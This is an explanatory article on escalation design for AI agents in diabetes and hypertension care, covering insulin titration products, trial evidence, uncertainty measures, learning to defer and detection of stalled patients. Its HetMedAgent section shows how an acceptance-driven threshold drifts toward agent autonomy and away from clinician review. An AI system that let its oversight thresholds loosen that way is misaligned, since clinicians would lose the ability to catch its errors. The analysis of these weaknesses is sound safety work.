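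Patients report their glucose, meals, doses and symptoms by typing or talking to the agent. UpDoc calls the product the first cleared medical software with patient-facing large language models, but a language model probably doesn't choose the dose. The product has separate conversation and clinical services, and the FDA-cleared plan for later changes requires the dosing logic to stay deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose. A mistake in the conversation could still affect the dose, for example if the agent recorded a spoken "118" as 180.

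UpDoc's limits differ from those of d-Nav, the earlier insulin system with which FDA compared it.

| | UpDoc | d-Nav |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one change | 20% up or down by default, unless the clinician specifies otherwise | 20% up or down, with a cap in units; increases of just under 30% in plans that include mealtime insulin |
| Increases | Every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin | At most once a week |
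| Decreases | Daily, but repeated decreases trigger a clinician's review | Daily |
| Symptoms | Can change the dose or lock the system | Patients don't enter them |

UpDoc can therefore raise a dose faster than its predecessor. A patient who starts on 20 units and gets a 20% increase every three days reaches about 41 units on day 12, after four increases. With weekly increases, the same doubling takes 28 days. Few patients should need their dose doubled, because it rises only while glucose stays above target, but the example shows why the maximum dose matters more than the limit on any single step. A physician who approves such a protocol approves every dose it can produce.

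The limits on increases and decreases differ because the two can cause harm at different speeds. In type 2 diabetes, a day of slightly too little insulin rarely causes an emergency, so the software can reduce the dose every day. Several reductions in a row suggest that something has changed. The patient may be eating less, or the kidneys may be clearing insulin more slowly, and a clinician needs to find out the cause.

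If the patient reports a symptom that the protocol covers, the system may adjust the dose or lock. For any other symptom, where a nurse would use judgement, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. This errs on the side of safety, but a patient who mentions a sore knee might lose her dose adjustments until somebody unlocks the system. The FDA documents don't give the frequency of such locks.

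UpDoc may change some limits after clearance without a new submission, because FDA approved a set of changes in advance. The set includes changes to the maximum dose a clinician can configure, the default range for fasting glucose and the definition of symptoms such as those of low blood sugar. The company must test each change and notify users. Clinics should then check whether the new defaults affect protocols they have already approved.

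UpDoc's own statements go further than the clearance documents, which describe instructions for insulin. The company says its platform also facilitates laboratory orders, and Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that clinical AI does things such as starting or stopping a medication. Vakili also said that physicians still double-check the system in practice, so early results from health systems using it will reflect both the limits and the extra checking.

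### Limits set by the company: MODI

MODI, which FDA cleared in September 2026, doesn't need a physician to set limits for each patient. According to DreaMed Diabetes, the app covers long-acting insulin, with or without rapid-acting insulin, and bases its recommendations on the patient's insulin and continuous glucose monitor data. Because MODI is a prescription product, a clinician still decides who gets it. After that, the patient depends on whatever limits the company has built into the algorithm.

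DreaMed's announcement gives no maximum dose, no largest permitted change and no list of symptoms that stop the recommendations. A physician couldn't tell from the announcement what the app would recommend to a patient who had been vomiting all day. The company may well have good answers, but a physician who prescribes the app needs to know them, particularly because she won't be entering any limits herself.

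Other products involve the physician more directly in dosing. DreaMed's Diary app shows patients an insulin plan that their clinician has approved, sometimes with help from the company's algorithm, according to AccessGUDID's *Diary Mobile App*. Dexcom's Smart Basal calculates daily recommendations for one long-acting insulin as directed by the patient's clinician, Patient Care Online (2025) reported when the FDA cleared it.

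Insulin pumps offer a precedent for less clinician involvement. FDA had already extended Insulet's SmartAdjust, software that adjusts a pump's insulin automatically, from type 1 diabetes to adults with type 2. But a pump delivers insulin in small amounts and can cut back within minutes when the sensor shows glucose falling. A long-acting injection can't be withdrawn and keeps working for about a day. Patients still see MODI's recommendation before injecting and can decline it, though those who trust the app may not.

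### What the insulin trials can show about safety

The randomised trial behind UpDoc's approach tested an older, simpler system. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, two of whom later founded UpDoc, recruited adults with type 2 diabetes from four Stanford primary care clinics between 2021 and 2022. Sixteen participants received an Amazon smart speaker with software that asked each day about their insulin and fasting glucose, then told them what dose to take. The other 16 received usual care and a speaker that reminded them to fill in a log. The dosing software followed fixed rules from published guidelines, within a protocol that each patient's clinician had selected, and used no large language model.

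After eight weeks, 13 of the 16 people using the dosing software (81%) had reached their target for fasting glucose, compared with 4 of 16 (25%) in usual care. The median time to the right dose was 15 days with the software, while fewer than half of the usual-care group reached the right dose within the 56 days. The software adjusted each person's dose an average of 7.3 times, compared with 1.6 times in usual care.

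This is good evidence that frequent adjustment within approved limits can work, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in control runs from 21 to 91 percentage points. Fasting glucose rose in the usual-care group, which may have exaggerated the software's advantage, and patients reported most of the data themselves. The trial also had no group in which a nurse or pharmacist adjusted doses every few days. Vakili attributes the result to the number of adjustments, so a well-staffed nursing team might have done as well.

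A University of Virginia trial used a more demanding comparison. According to UVA Health's *New Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds*, 30 people adjusted their own insulin for 16 weeks, using either an algorithm's weekly recommendations or their own blood sugar monitoring. Time in a safe glucose range rose from 54.1% to 75.3% with the algorithm and from 50.2% to 55.3% without it. Because both groups could change their doses between visits, long gaps in care are less likely to explain the algorithm's advantage, but its users also had the benefit of a continuous glucose monitor.

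Nayak and colleagues recorded 11 episodes of mild low blood sugar with the software and 10 with usual care, and no severe episodes in either group. The software reduced the dose in response to all 11. Clinicians also changed the protocols of 4 of the 16 patients, mostly to adjust parameters such as the glucose target or the maximum dose. The limits therefore needed some human attention even in an eight-week trial.

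The absence of severe episodes is weak evidence about how often they happen. If the software caused severe low blood sugar in one patient in a hundred every eight weeks, there would still be an 85% chance that none of 16 patients had an episode in that time (0.99¹⁶). For a risk of one in a thousand, researchers would need about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Eight weeks is also too short to include many of the events that make a stable dose dangerous, such as a winter infection or a gradual decline in kidney function.

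Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, found seven randomised trials, five in type 1 diabetes, and judged them too different to combine. None showed an increase in severe low blood sugar, but one had only six participants. Another compared an AI system with senior endocrinologists in Chinese hospitals for five days and found similar glucose control. Physicians accepted 98.9% of the system's recommendations, so the result applies to a system supervised by physicians on a hospital ward, where staff could respond quickly to a low glucose reading.

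MODI has a safety trial, but FDA cleared the app before the trial was due to finish. Veeva's *Safety evaluation of MODI, an insulin titration algorithm in adults with diabetes* lists a 13-week study of about 102 people with type 1 or type 2 diabetes. The main outcome is the share of time their glucose is below 54 mg/dL, a clearly dangerous level. Syfrah (2026) gives the expected completion date as January 2027. Time below 54 is a sensible choice because it can reveal a problem before anyone has a seizure. But everyone in the study uses the algorithm, so there is no control group, and 102 people are too few to measure the rate of severe episodes.

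The escalation rule depends on that rate. If 3% of insulin increases are wrong and 1% of the wrong ones cause severe low blood sugar, as assumed in the earlier example, there would be three severe episodes per 10,000 increases. To support that assumption with 95% confidence, a clinic would need roughly 10,000 increases without a severe episode. The Stanford software made about 117 adjustments, some of them reductions. At that pace, 10,000 adjustments would take nearly 1,400 patients eight weeks.

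## Escalating when the agent is uncertain or the patient is unusual

Whether a review is worthwhile depends on p, the chance that a proposed action is wrong. The clinic has to estimate p for each patient, and the estimate usually comes from the agent that proposed the action. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, see this as a weakness of letting agents work while clinicians only monitor them. The clinician hears about a difficult case only if the agent recognises the difficulty, and Goodman and Morgan argue that AI is much worse at admitting uncertainty than at passing medical exams.

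### Four ways to measure uncertainty

The simplest method is to ask the agent to state its confidence in each proposal, such as 90% that a dose should rise. This can reveal doubts the model can express, such as when two readings conflict. But many models report high confidence even when they are wrong. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) cites an audit of models that read brain scans, in which average confidence on wrong answers was between 82% and 97%.

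Developers can instead use the probabilities the model assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) as it wrote the answer. These can differ widely from the model's stated confidence. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Mistral-7B, questions with no correct option. Its stated confidence averaged 99.8%, while its token probabilities averaged 65.7%. But token probabilities measure how likely the model was to produce that wording, and a likely wording can still be medically wrong. Some commercial models also don't provide them.

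Another method is to run the agent several times on the same case and count how often it reaches the same answer. This catches answers that depend on chance. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) compared this method with stated confidence, using a small model, Qwen3-8B, on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Each measure was scored by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Stated confidence scored 0.585. Agreement across eight runs scored 0.677, which is better but still weak.

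Agreement between runs can't catch an error the model makes every time. All eight runs gave the same answer to 746 of the MedQA questions, and 100 of these unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. An agent that has learned the wrong kidney-function cut-off for metformin will apply it in all eight runs.

Wang, Wang and Yang tried to expose such errors by searching medical texts for evidence against each unanimous answer and asking the model again. The model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers, depending on the question set, and 3.3% to 5.5% of its correct ones. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning, but at least 73% of the wrong answers stayed the same.

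A clinic can also compare different models. This catches errors that only one model makes but misses errors they share, which are likely when the models learned from the same texts. Models may also disagree too often for disagreement to be a practical trigger for escalation. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three recent models the same 200 descriptions of synthetic patients. Each model could make a diagnosis, ask for more information or hand the case to a clinician. In 137 cases, the models did not all choose the same option. A clinic that escalated every such disagreement would send 69% of these cases to its clinicians.

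Conformal prediction turns a measure of uncertainty into a set of possible answers with a guaranteed error rate. Suppose an agent assigns probabilities to raising, keeping or lowering a dose. The clinic checks what probability the agent gave the correct answer in past cases where that answer is known. If it was at least 15% in nine out of ten cases, the clinic includes every option with a probability of 15% or more in the set for each new patient. The exact method adds a small correction for the limited number of past cases. A patient with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% gets two options, raise and keep, so the agent escalates. With probabilities of 93%, 5% and 2%, only "raise" remains and the agent can proceed.

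The set is guaranteed to contain the correct answer for at least 90% of new patients, on average, but the agent can still be wrong more than 10% of the time when only one option remains. If 50 patients get larger sets that always include the correct answer, and another 50 get a single option that is wrong for 10 of them, the sets still contain the correct answer for 90% of patients. But the agent acts only on the single options, and 20% of those are wrong.

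The guarantee also requires that new patients resemble past ones. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that the guarantee is weaker than it appears when the patient population changes.

### Calibration and the choice of a threshold

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Researchers often measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

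Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Expected calibration error | Share of wrong answers with confidence below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 0.040 | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 0.119 | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 0.193 | 16% |
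| Llama-3-8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 0.171 | 11% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 0.489 | 1% |

If a clinic escalated every answer with a stated confidence below 80%, it would catch 80% of GPT-5's errors but only 17% of GPT-4o's. A clinic therefore has to set the threshold for the particular model it uses, and reset it when it switches to a newer one. None of these five models is current, so the figures are weak evidence about the newest systems.

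Good calibration alone doesn't show which cases to escalate. A model that assigns 83% confidence to every answer and gets 83% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help anyone find the wrong answers.

To choose a threshold, a clinic needs past cases in which someone has determined whether the agent was right. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 proposed dose changes, 60 of them wrong. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) similarly shows the share of a medical image model's errors caught at each threshold.

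| Agent acts alone if confidence is at least | Actions it takes alone | Wrong actions among these | Error rate | Errors sent to a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 3 | 0.6% | 57 of 60 |
| 90% | 700 | 11 | 1.6% | 49 of 60 |
| 80% | 900 | 30 | 3.3% | 30 of 60 |
| No threshold | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% | 0 of 60 |

Suppose the clinic will accept an error rate of at most 2% among the actions the agent takes alone. At a threshold of 90%, the agent made 11 errors in 700 actions, which is under 2% but could easily be luck. If the true error rate were 2%, the clinic would still see 11 or fewer errors about a quarter of the time. At a threshold of 95%, it would see 3 or fewer errors in 500 actions only about 1% of the time, so this threshold is much safer to rely on, though it sends 500 cases to clinicians instead of 300.

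Wang, Wang and Yang use this kind of test to guarantee an error rate. They test several thresholds and, of those that pass, choose the one that lets the system answer the most questions. Because each extra threshold adds another chance of passing by luck, they make the test stricter as the number of thresholds grows. In the example, dividing a 5% overall risk of a false pass among four thresholds allows 1.25% for each, and the 95% threshold still passes.

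Their results show that a strict error limit requires a lot of calibration data. With a 15% limit, the system could answer 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. It couldn't meet a 10% limit until the researchers enlarged the calibration set to 875 questions, and then it could answer only 22%. Even a 10% error rate would be far too high for insulin doses. A larger model might do better, but the researchers tested only small models on multiple-choice questions.

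The clinic also has to decide what counts as an error. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) judges a proposed prescription by whether it matches the treating physician's choice, but acknowledges that a match doesn't prove the treatment was best. In hypertension, the same standard would count a needed dose increase as an error whenever the physician had put it off. An escalation threshold based on such data would make the agent escalate the changes that therapeutic inertia delays.

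### Patients unlike those in the data

All four measures can fail when a patient is unlike those in the model's training data. A model trained mostly on middle-aged adults may have learned to raise insulin when fasting glucose is 190. For a frail 88-year-old on dialysis, whose body clears insulin slowly, it may propose the usual increase with high confidence in every run. A second model trained on similar data may propose the same increase. The conformal guarantee doesn't help either, because it applies only if the patient resembles the past cases.

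Singh and colleagues therefore propose a separate function for detecting unusual patients. They would send these patients to a clinician even when the agent is confident, and the agent would take no action until the clinician decides. Their examples are unusual combinations of diseases, unusual responses to treatment, and demographic groups with few members in the training data. They haven't tested a method for detecting any of these.

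One proposed method is to measure how far a patient is from the training data. The software describes each patient by a list of numbers, such as age, weight, kidney function and current doses, and puts these on a common scale. It then measures the patient's distance from the most similar past patients. A clinic could flag anyone who is further from their closest matches than 99% of past patients are from theirs, though this would also flag about 1% of ordinary patients.

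A distance measure can detect unusual combinations of ordinary values, which checking each value separately would miss. For example, a weight of 48 kg and a nightly dose of 70 units of insulin may each be within the normal range of the data, but hardly anyone that light takes that much.

But the software can't identify which differences matter medically. Pregnancy changes perhaps one entry in a list of fifty, so a pregnant woman may appear close to many past patients, even though lisinopril can harm the fetus. A clinic should write rules for conditions like this. Distance also depends on what the record contains, so a man who has started taking a friend's steroid tablets will look ordinary if nobody has recorded it. Clinics that use a commercial language model can't see its training data, so they have to measure distance from the patients on whom they tested the agent.

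Monitoring by subgroup can find problems that distance misses, because it measures how often the agent is wrong. Suppose an agent makes errors in 2% of 950 typical patients and 20% of 50 patients on dialysis. The overall error rate is only 2.9%, which may satisfy a clinic that doesn't check subgroups. *OmniMed-Jev* cites a study with a similar finding about escalation. When a model's confidence was badly calibrated for under-represented conditions, letting it abstain did harm in those conditions even though its overall calibration looked good.

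Small groups make this monitoring difficult. If an agent makes no errors in 47 patients, its true error rate could still be about 6%. The clinic could escalate everyone in a small group until there is enough evidence, but these patients would then wait longer than others for treatment changes. If the clinic's reviewers are slow, this caution could leave under-represented patients with worse control of their disease.

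### Do models know when to stop?

Tahermazandarani and colleagues also tested whether models can detect when they can't answer a question. They replaced the correct option in each of the 500 questions with an option for insufficient information. GPT-5, the best calibrated model on the original questions, chose the new option only 19.2% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest rate of the five models, at 38.2%.

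GPT-5's confidence was more useful than its choice of option. Its average confidence fell from 81% to 69%, and about 77% of its wrong answers came with confidence below 80%. An external threshold of 80% would therefore have caught most of the errors that the model failed to flag. The test is somewhat artificial because the questions still contained all the clinical information, so a model that picked the nearest remaining option had misjudged the options more than the patient.

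When the researchers left the correct answers in place but warned the models in the instructions that the information might be insufficient, average confidence fell by only about 4 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and by less than 2 for the other models. A clinic therefore can't rely on telling an agent to be careful.

Yang and Wu tested newer models on 50 synthetic patients, revealing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence for each without telling the models how much was missing. Gemini 3.7 Flash made a diagnosis in 92% of cases both when it had 75% of the evidence and when it had all of it. Qwen 3.8 asked for more information in 80% of cases when it had 25% of the evidence, and in half of cases when it had all of it. GPT 5.6 Terra handed cases to a clinician more often than Gemini did.

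These differences mean that a clinic's choice of model alone can change its clinicians' workload. They don't show which model was safest, because a careful physician might also want information that the dataset lacks. The researchers also checked whether Qwen asked for the right information. Qwen made a diagnosis in 68% of cases after receiving the item it had chosen, compared with 57% after a random item, but the evidence for a real difference was inconclusive. Receiving the chosen item rather than a random one had a clearer effect on whether Qwen made a diagnosis than on whether the diagnosis was correct.

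Sometimes the right response is to wait. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) describes a case in which a model chose the answer marked correct, but a clinician thought it was too early to decide without seeing whether the symptoms would subside. The clinician deferred judgement in 6 of 16 sampled cases, while the model deferred in 4 of the full set of 60. These rates can't be compared directly because the sample was small and the researchers deliberately chose varied cases. But chronic care involves many decisions about whether to wait, and a test with one correct answer per question can't measure how well an agent makes them.

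### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold depends only on how likely the agent is to be wrong, not on whether the clinician would do better. *Answer or Defer?* traces the threshold approach to Chow's reject option, which formalised the trade-off between making errors and declining to answer. Learning to defer extends this by training a model to identify which cases a human should take. In the original version of learning to defer, developers train the predictive model together with the rule for handing over cases, so the model can specialise in the cases it will keep.

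*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) describes the aim as minimising the expected cost of the whole system, including errors and the cost of deferring. For a single patient, if every error costs the same, this means deferring when

m > h + k

where m is the chance that the agent is wrong, h is the chance that the clinician is wrong, and k is the cost of handing over the case, as a fraction of the cost of an error. Suppose k is 3 percentage points and the agent has a 10% chance of error for each of two patients. If the clinician's chance of error is 4% for one patient and 10% for the other, the rule defers only the first (10 > 7, but 10 < 13). A confidence threshold would treat them identically. The rule has the same logic as the earlier comparison of what review prevents with what it costs, but it estimates the clinician's skill for each patient.

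Many clinics buy access to a language model that they can't retrain. A two-stage version of the method suits them better because it leaves that model unchanged and trains only a second model to decide when to defer. Training still needs past cases that contain the agent's answer, the clinician's answer and the correct answer. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* notes that researchers usually simulate the human's answers, and *L2D-Clinical* (2026), a system for classifying medical text, defers to another language model. The correct answer can be especially hard to obtain in chronic care, because it may take months to learn whether a dose change was right, and even then nobody sees what the alternative would have done.

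The method also assumes that clinicians perform as well on a case the AI has handed over as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this on 259 hospital clinicians, who decided how to treat real past patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians decided correctly 62% of the time when working alone and 50% of the time when they saw incorrect AI predictions. For a second group, a message that the model was deferring to them replaced the incorrect predictions, and accuracy partly recovered. But this group withheld needed treatment more often than clinicians working alone, perhaps because they took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

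This result comes from written cases in acute care, and the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. An agent that escalates a high blood pressure reading may not have the same effect. If it does, the escalation itself could make a physician less likely to raise the dose, and a developer who calculated h from clinicians working alone would overestimate the benefit of deferring.

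### HetMedAgent's moving threshold

A clinic could also let its threshold adjust as clinicians respond to escalations. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, HetMedAgent, which predicts whether a heart patient will need hospital admission, for what cause, and how severe the case will be. Specialist models interpret heart ultrasound reports and electrocardiograms, and GPT-4o combines their findings. HetMedAgent only makes recommendations, even in cases it doesn't escalate.

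The system calculates an uncertainty score between 0 and 1 as the average of three parts:

- one minus the confidence of the more confident specialist, based on token probabilities
- the disagreement between the specialists' findings
- the lack of similarity between successive steps in GPT-4o's reasoning.

With specialist confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, a disagreement of 0.28 and a third part of 0.30, the score is (0.10 + 0.28 + 0.30) / 3, or about 0.23. HetMedAgent escalates when the score exceeds a threshold, initially 0.5. Low confidence can't trigger an escalation by itself, because each part counts for a third and even zero confidence from both specialists would add only 0.33. The third part can miss a mistake that is repeated at every step, because the reasoning will still look coherent.

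With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the system escalated 114 of 613 test cases, and its predictions were better on the cases it kept than on those it escalated. The score therefore does identify harder cases. In the adaptive version, the threshold rises by 0.001 whenever a clinician accepts an escalated decision and falls by 0.001 whenever the clinician modifies it. If clinicians modify a share q of the escalated decisions, the expected change per escalation is

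0.001 × (1 − 2q)

This is positive whenever q is below one half, so the threshold drifts towards more autonomy even if clinicians correct a large minority of decisions.

| Escalated decisions that clinicians modify | Expected change per escalation | Threshold after 500 escalations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.0008 | 0.9 |
| 30% | +0.0004 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 70% | −0.0004 | 0.3 |

If clinicians modify 30% of the escalated decisions, the threshold rises by about 0.2 over 500 escalations. Only 19% of the test cases scored above 0.5, so a threshold of 0.7 would probably send clinicians very few cases. In practice, the share they modify should increase as the threshold rises, because the remaining escalations are harder, and the threshold stops rising once they modify half. But the agent would then be acting alone on cases just below the threshold, where clinicians might have modified 30%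 or 40% of its decisions. That may be tolerable for some predictions, but it would be dangerous for insulin decisions.

The clinic could fix this with unequal steps. If an acceptance raises the threshold by 0.001 and a modification lowers it by 0.019, the two balance when clinicians modify 5% of escalated decisions (0.001 ÷ 0.020). The clinic could also set different steps for different actions, depending on the harm an error would cause. Wang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their score ignores clinical severity, and suggest that future work adjust the threshold for it.

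The adaptive version escalated 97 cases, 17 fewer than the fixed one. The researchers count this as an improvement because the ratio of prediction quality on the cases the system kept to prediction quality on those it escalated rose from 1.47 to 1.68. But this ratio can rise even when the system makes more errors on the cases it keeps, if its predictions on the escalated cases worsen proportionally more. The researchers also simulated the clinicians' feedback from the known outcomes, so the simulated clinicians accepted only correct decisions. Real clinicians will accept some wrong decisions out of automation bias, and each of these acceptances will also raise the threshold.

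HetMedAgent learns nothing from cases it doesn't escalate, because its threshold changes only after a clinician has dealt with an escalation. If the system is confidently wrong about patients on dialysis, their scores stay below the threshold and no clinician corrects the errors. Meanwhile, the threshold can rise when clinicians accept the agent's output in other patients' cases, and the system receives less feedback as it rises. To find such errors, clinicians have to review some of the cases in which the agent was confident.

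## Escalating when a patient has stopped improving

A patient can spend a year above target without triggering an escalation for risk or uncertainty. Suppose a woman measures her blood pressure at home every day for a year, and her systolic pressure stays between 144 and 150. If the clinic's emergency threshold for a single reading is 180, none of her 365 readings will reach it. The agent may be confident about every reading, and she may resemble thousands of past patients. Limits on the risk of an action don't help either if the agent only proposes another reminder to measure. Sentinel is instructed not to escalate a reading solely because the disease has long been uncontrolled. That makes sense for sorting readings by urgency, but it means these patients need another route to a clinician.

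### How long patients wait for a change in treatment

Therapeutic inertia affects diseases that often have no symptoms, such as hypertension and diabetes. In *Clinical inertia*, Phillips, Branch and colleagues (2001) blamed it on physicians overestimating the care they provide, "soft" reasons for not changing treatment yet, and a lack of training and organisation aimed at reaching targets. Singh and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Okonofua and colleagues, who said therapeutic inertia impedes US goals for blood pressure control.

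Delays in intensifying diabetes treatment are long. *Therapeutic inertia in the treatment of hyperglycaemia* (Khunti, Gomes and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the studies that had measured them. *Complementary Yet Distinct Roles of GLP-1 Receptor Agonists and SGLT2 Inhibitors* reports that clinicians took more than a year on average to intensify treatment after a high HbA1c, with a range of 0.3 to 7.2 years. *Clinical Inertia in the Management of Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* cites a study in which the median wait was 17.1 months for patients with an HbA1c of 8.0% to 9.9%, and still 10.1 months for those above 10%. *Temporal trends in the starting of insulin therapy in type 2 diabetes* reports that Italian clinicians began prescribing long-acting insulin only modestly earlier over 15 years, and that patients who started fast-acting insulin between 2015 and 2019 had an average HbA1c of 9.1%.

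Estimates of how often clinicians leave treatment unchanged when blood pressure is uncontrolled vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Guidance for the Interpretation of Continual Cuffless Blood Pressure Data* reports a figure of up to 87% of visits. *Antihypertensive treatment in a general uncontrolled hypertensive population in Belgium and Luxembourg*, a survey of 1,852 patients, found unchanged treatment in only 16%, but the general practitioners knew the survey's purpose, and the researchers think the true figure is higher. In Malaysia, *Treatment intensification and therapeutic inertia of antihypertensive therapy* found inertia in 38.6% of 6,956 patients who also had diabetes. That study counted only added drugs as intensification, so it would have recorded a dose increase as inertia.

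Alerting physicians may not be enough to change this. *Clinical inertia in asthma* describes a study in which remote monitoring alerted physicians when a patient's home blood pressure averaged high over two weeks. More than half said they didn't intensify treatment because they judged the pressure acceptable. An escalation should therefore give the physician more than the latest average, such as how long the pressure has been high and what the treatment should have achieved by now.

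### Three kinds of stall

Singh and colleagues call a patient stalled when the disease stays uncontrolled for substantially longer than the treatment should take to work. Inertia, as *Clinical Inertia and Outpatient Medical Errors* defines it, is narrower because it also requires that no clinician has suitably intensified the drugs within a set period. A patient whose physician has promptly raised the dose twice without effect has stalled, but not because of inertia.

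The clock starts when the system first records the patient as uncontrolled. Singh and colleagues then define three stalls:

- In a progress stall, the deadline passes without a meaningful first improvement, such as a fall of 15 mmHg in systolic pressure or 1.0 percentage point in HbA1c.
- In an intermediate stall, the patient has made that first improvement but takes too long to reach the next milestone. This could be a milder stage of hypertension or the full target dose of a drug.
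- In a regression stall, the patient reached control but has since been out of control for longer than a set recovery period.

Singh and colleagues suggest an initial progress-stall deadline of 8 weeks for hypertension, because patients on two recommended drugs should first improve within 6 to 8 weeks. They suggest 16 weeks for type 2 diabetes, because metformin, whose dose is increased over time, takes longer to work. They give no figures for the other two deadlines. The software needs only a clock and a record of the patient's milestones to detect a stall, so it can detect one even when the agent's assessment of the patient is wrong.

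However, these definitions can miss a patient who improves but never reaches control. If a man's systolic pressure falls from 180 to 155 and his drugs are at their target doses, he has passed both improvement milestones, and he can't have a regression stall because he has never reached control. He could stay at 155 for years without triggering an escalation. A clinic can close this gap by adding a deadline for getting from the intermediate milestone to control.

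The formula for a progress stall can also flag a patient who is doing well. It checks the time elapsed and the size of the improvement, but not whether the patient is still uncontrolled, a condition that appears only in the accompanying text. If a woman's blood pressure falls from 140 to 128 mmHg, she has reached her target, but software that follows the formula literally would escalate her case because the fall is only 12 mmHg.

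A single low reading can hide the fact that a patient has stopped improving. Singh and colleagues count the first improvement from one observation. In their simulation, 96% of the hypertension patients treated by simulated clinicians recorded a 15 mmHg fall at some point, yet the average reduction was only 13.8 mmHg, which suggests that many reached the milestone only briefly. Home readings vary from day to day, so a clinic would do better to compare weekly averages.

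### What happens at week eight

Singh and colleagues want the agent to respond when a patient stops improving by increasing outreach without asking for approval, through calls, bookings and requests for more measurements. At the same time, it passes the treatment decision to a clinician as a higher priority. It may also try outreach it would normally rule out as unlikely to succeed. The rules on consent and frequency of contact still apply.

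For example, a 58-year-old man's systolic pressure averages 158 mmHg at the start and 149 at week 8. His pressure needed to fall by 15 mmHg but fell by only 9, which counts as a progress stall. The agent calls to ask whether he is taking his tablets, checks that he has collected them from the pharmacy, requests a week of morning and evening readings, and books a visit. Meanwhile, his physician receives the case with his readings, his current doses, and the date of the last change.

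The right response depends on the man's medication level. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, a blood pressure treatment reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−w/4) of its full effect after w weeks, or 86% at week 8. The full effect averages 10 mmHg at the first medication level and 20 mmHg at the second. After eight weeks of taking every tablet, a typical simulated patient's blood pressure would therefore have fallen by about 8.6 mmHg at the first level and 17.3 at the second. If the man is at the first level, his treatment is working about as well as expected and he needs more of it. If he is at the second, his blood pressure should have fallen further, and the physician should find out whether he takes the tablets before adding another.

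The date of the last change matters because the weeks are counted from before treatment starts, so that the agent can catch patients whom nobody has treated. But if the man's physician moved him straight to the second level in week 6, his blood pressure would be expected to fall by only about 8 mmHg by week 8, and he may just need more time.

Many patients have several chronic diseases and can stop improving in more than one. Singh and colleagues propose that the agent rank these diseases by how much the available actions would reduce the patient's overall risk of heart, kidney and metabolic disease, and address the highest-ranked first. They expect this to favour SGLT2 inhibitors, which treat diabetes, kidney disease and heart failure. The ranking depends on good estimates of each action's effect on overall risk, which the paper doesn't supply.

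### Checking that the stall is real

A quarterly HbA1c test can make a patient appear stalled when she is improving. Suppose a woman starts a diabetes drug with an HbA1c of 8.8% and has a test every 12 weeks. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, a diabetes drug has reached a fraction 1 − e^(−w/8) of its full effect after w weeks. If the full effect for her is 1.2 percentage points, her results look like this:

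| Week | Actual HbA1c | Actual fall | Latest result in her record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8% | 0 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 7.9% | 0.9 | 7.9% |
| 16 | 7.8% | 1.0 | 7.9%, four weeks old |
| 24 | 7.7% | 1.1 | 7.7% |

At week 16, the agent records a stall because her latest result shows a fall of only 0.9, although the fall has by then reached the required 1.0. The error would last until week 24. The agent should therefore first get a new measurement, which it can book itself if her physician has written a standing order. Singh and colleagues' simulation couldn't reveal this problem because it measured HbA1c every week.

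If she had missed the week-12 test, her record would still show 8.8% at week 16, and nobody would know whether the drug was working. The agent should then report that the test is overdue. If it reported treatment failure instead, her physician might add a drug she doesn't need.

Remeasuring can become a form of inertia, as when a physician keeps deciding to check again at the next visit. A clinic could allow two weeks for one new test, then send the case to the clinician with or without a result.

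### When a task is late

Some patients fail to improve because a planned step in their care never happened. *From Single Chatbots to Governed Agent Ecosystems* (Dhar, Singh and Manikonda, 2026) proposes a framework for hospital agents that tracks tasks such as imaging orders, bed assignments and insurance claims. Each task's data include a flag for whether it missed its deadline when AI assisted with the work. The software marks a task for escalation if it missed the deadline or if its risk is high or safety-critical. Lateness can also raise the risk rating, so a late triage or medication task moves from high to safety-critical. Dhar and colleagues developed these rules on synthetic data. The deadlines apply to hospital work and do not measure whether a patient's disease is under control.

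A chronic care clinic needs to track both its tasks and its patients' progress, because each can go wrong without the other.

| | Patient is improving | Patient has stalled |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks are on time | Continue | Review the treatment and whether the patient is taking it |
| A task is late | Complete the task | Complete the task, and take the delay into account when judging the treatment |

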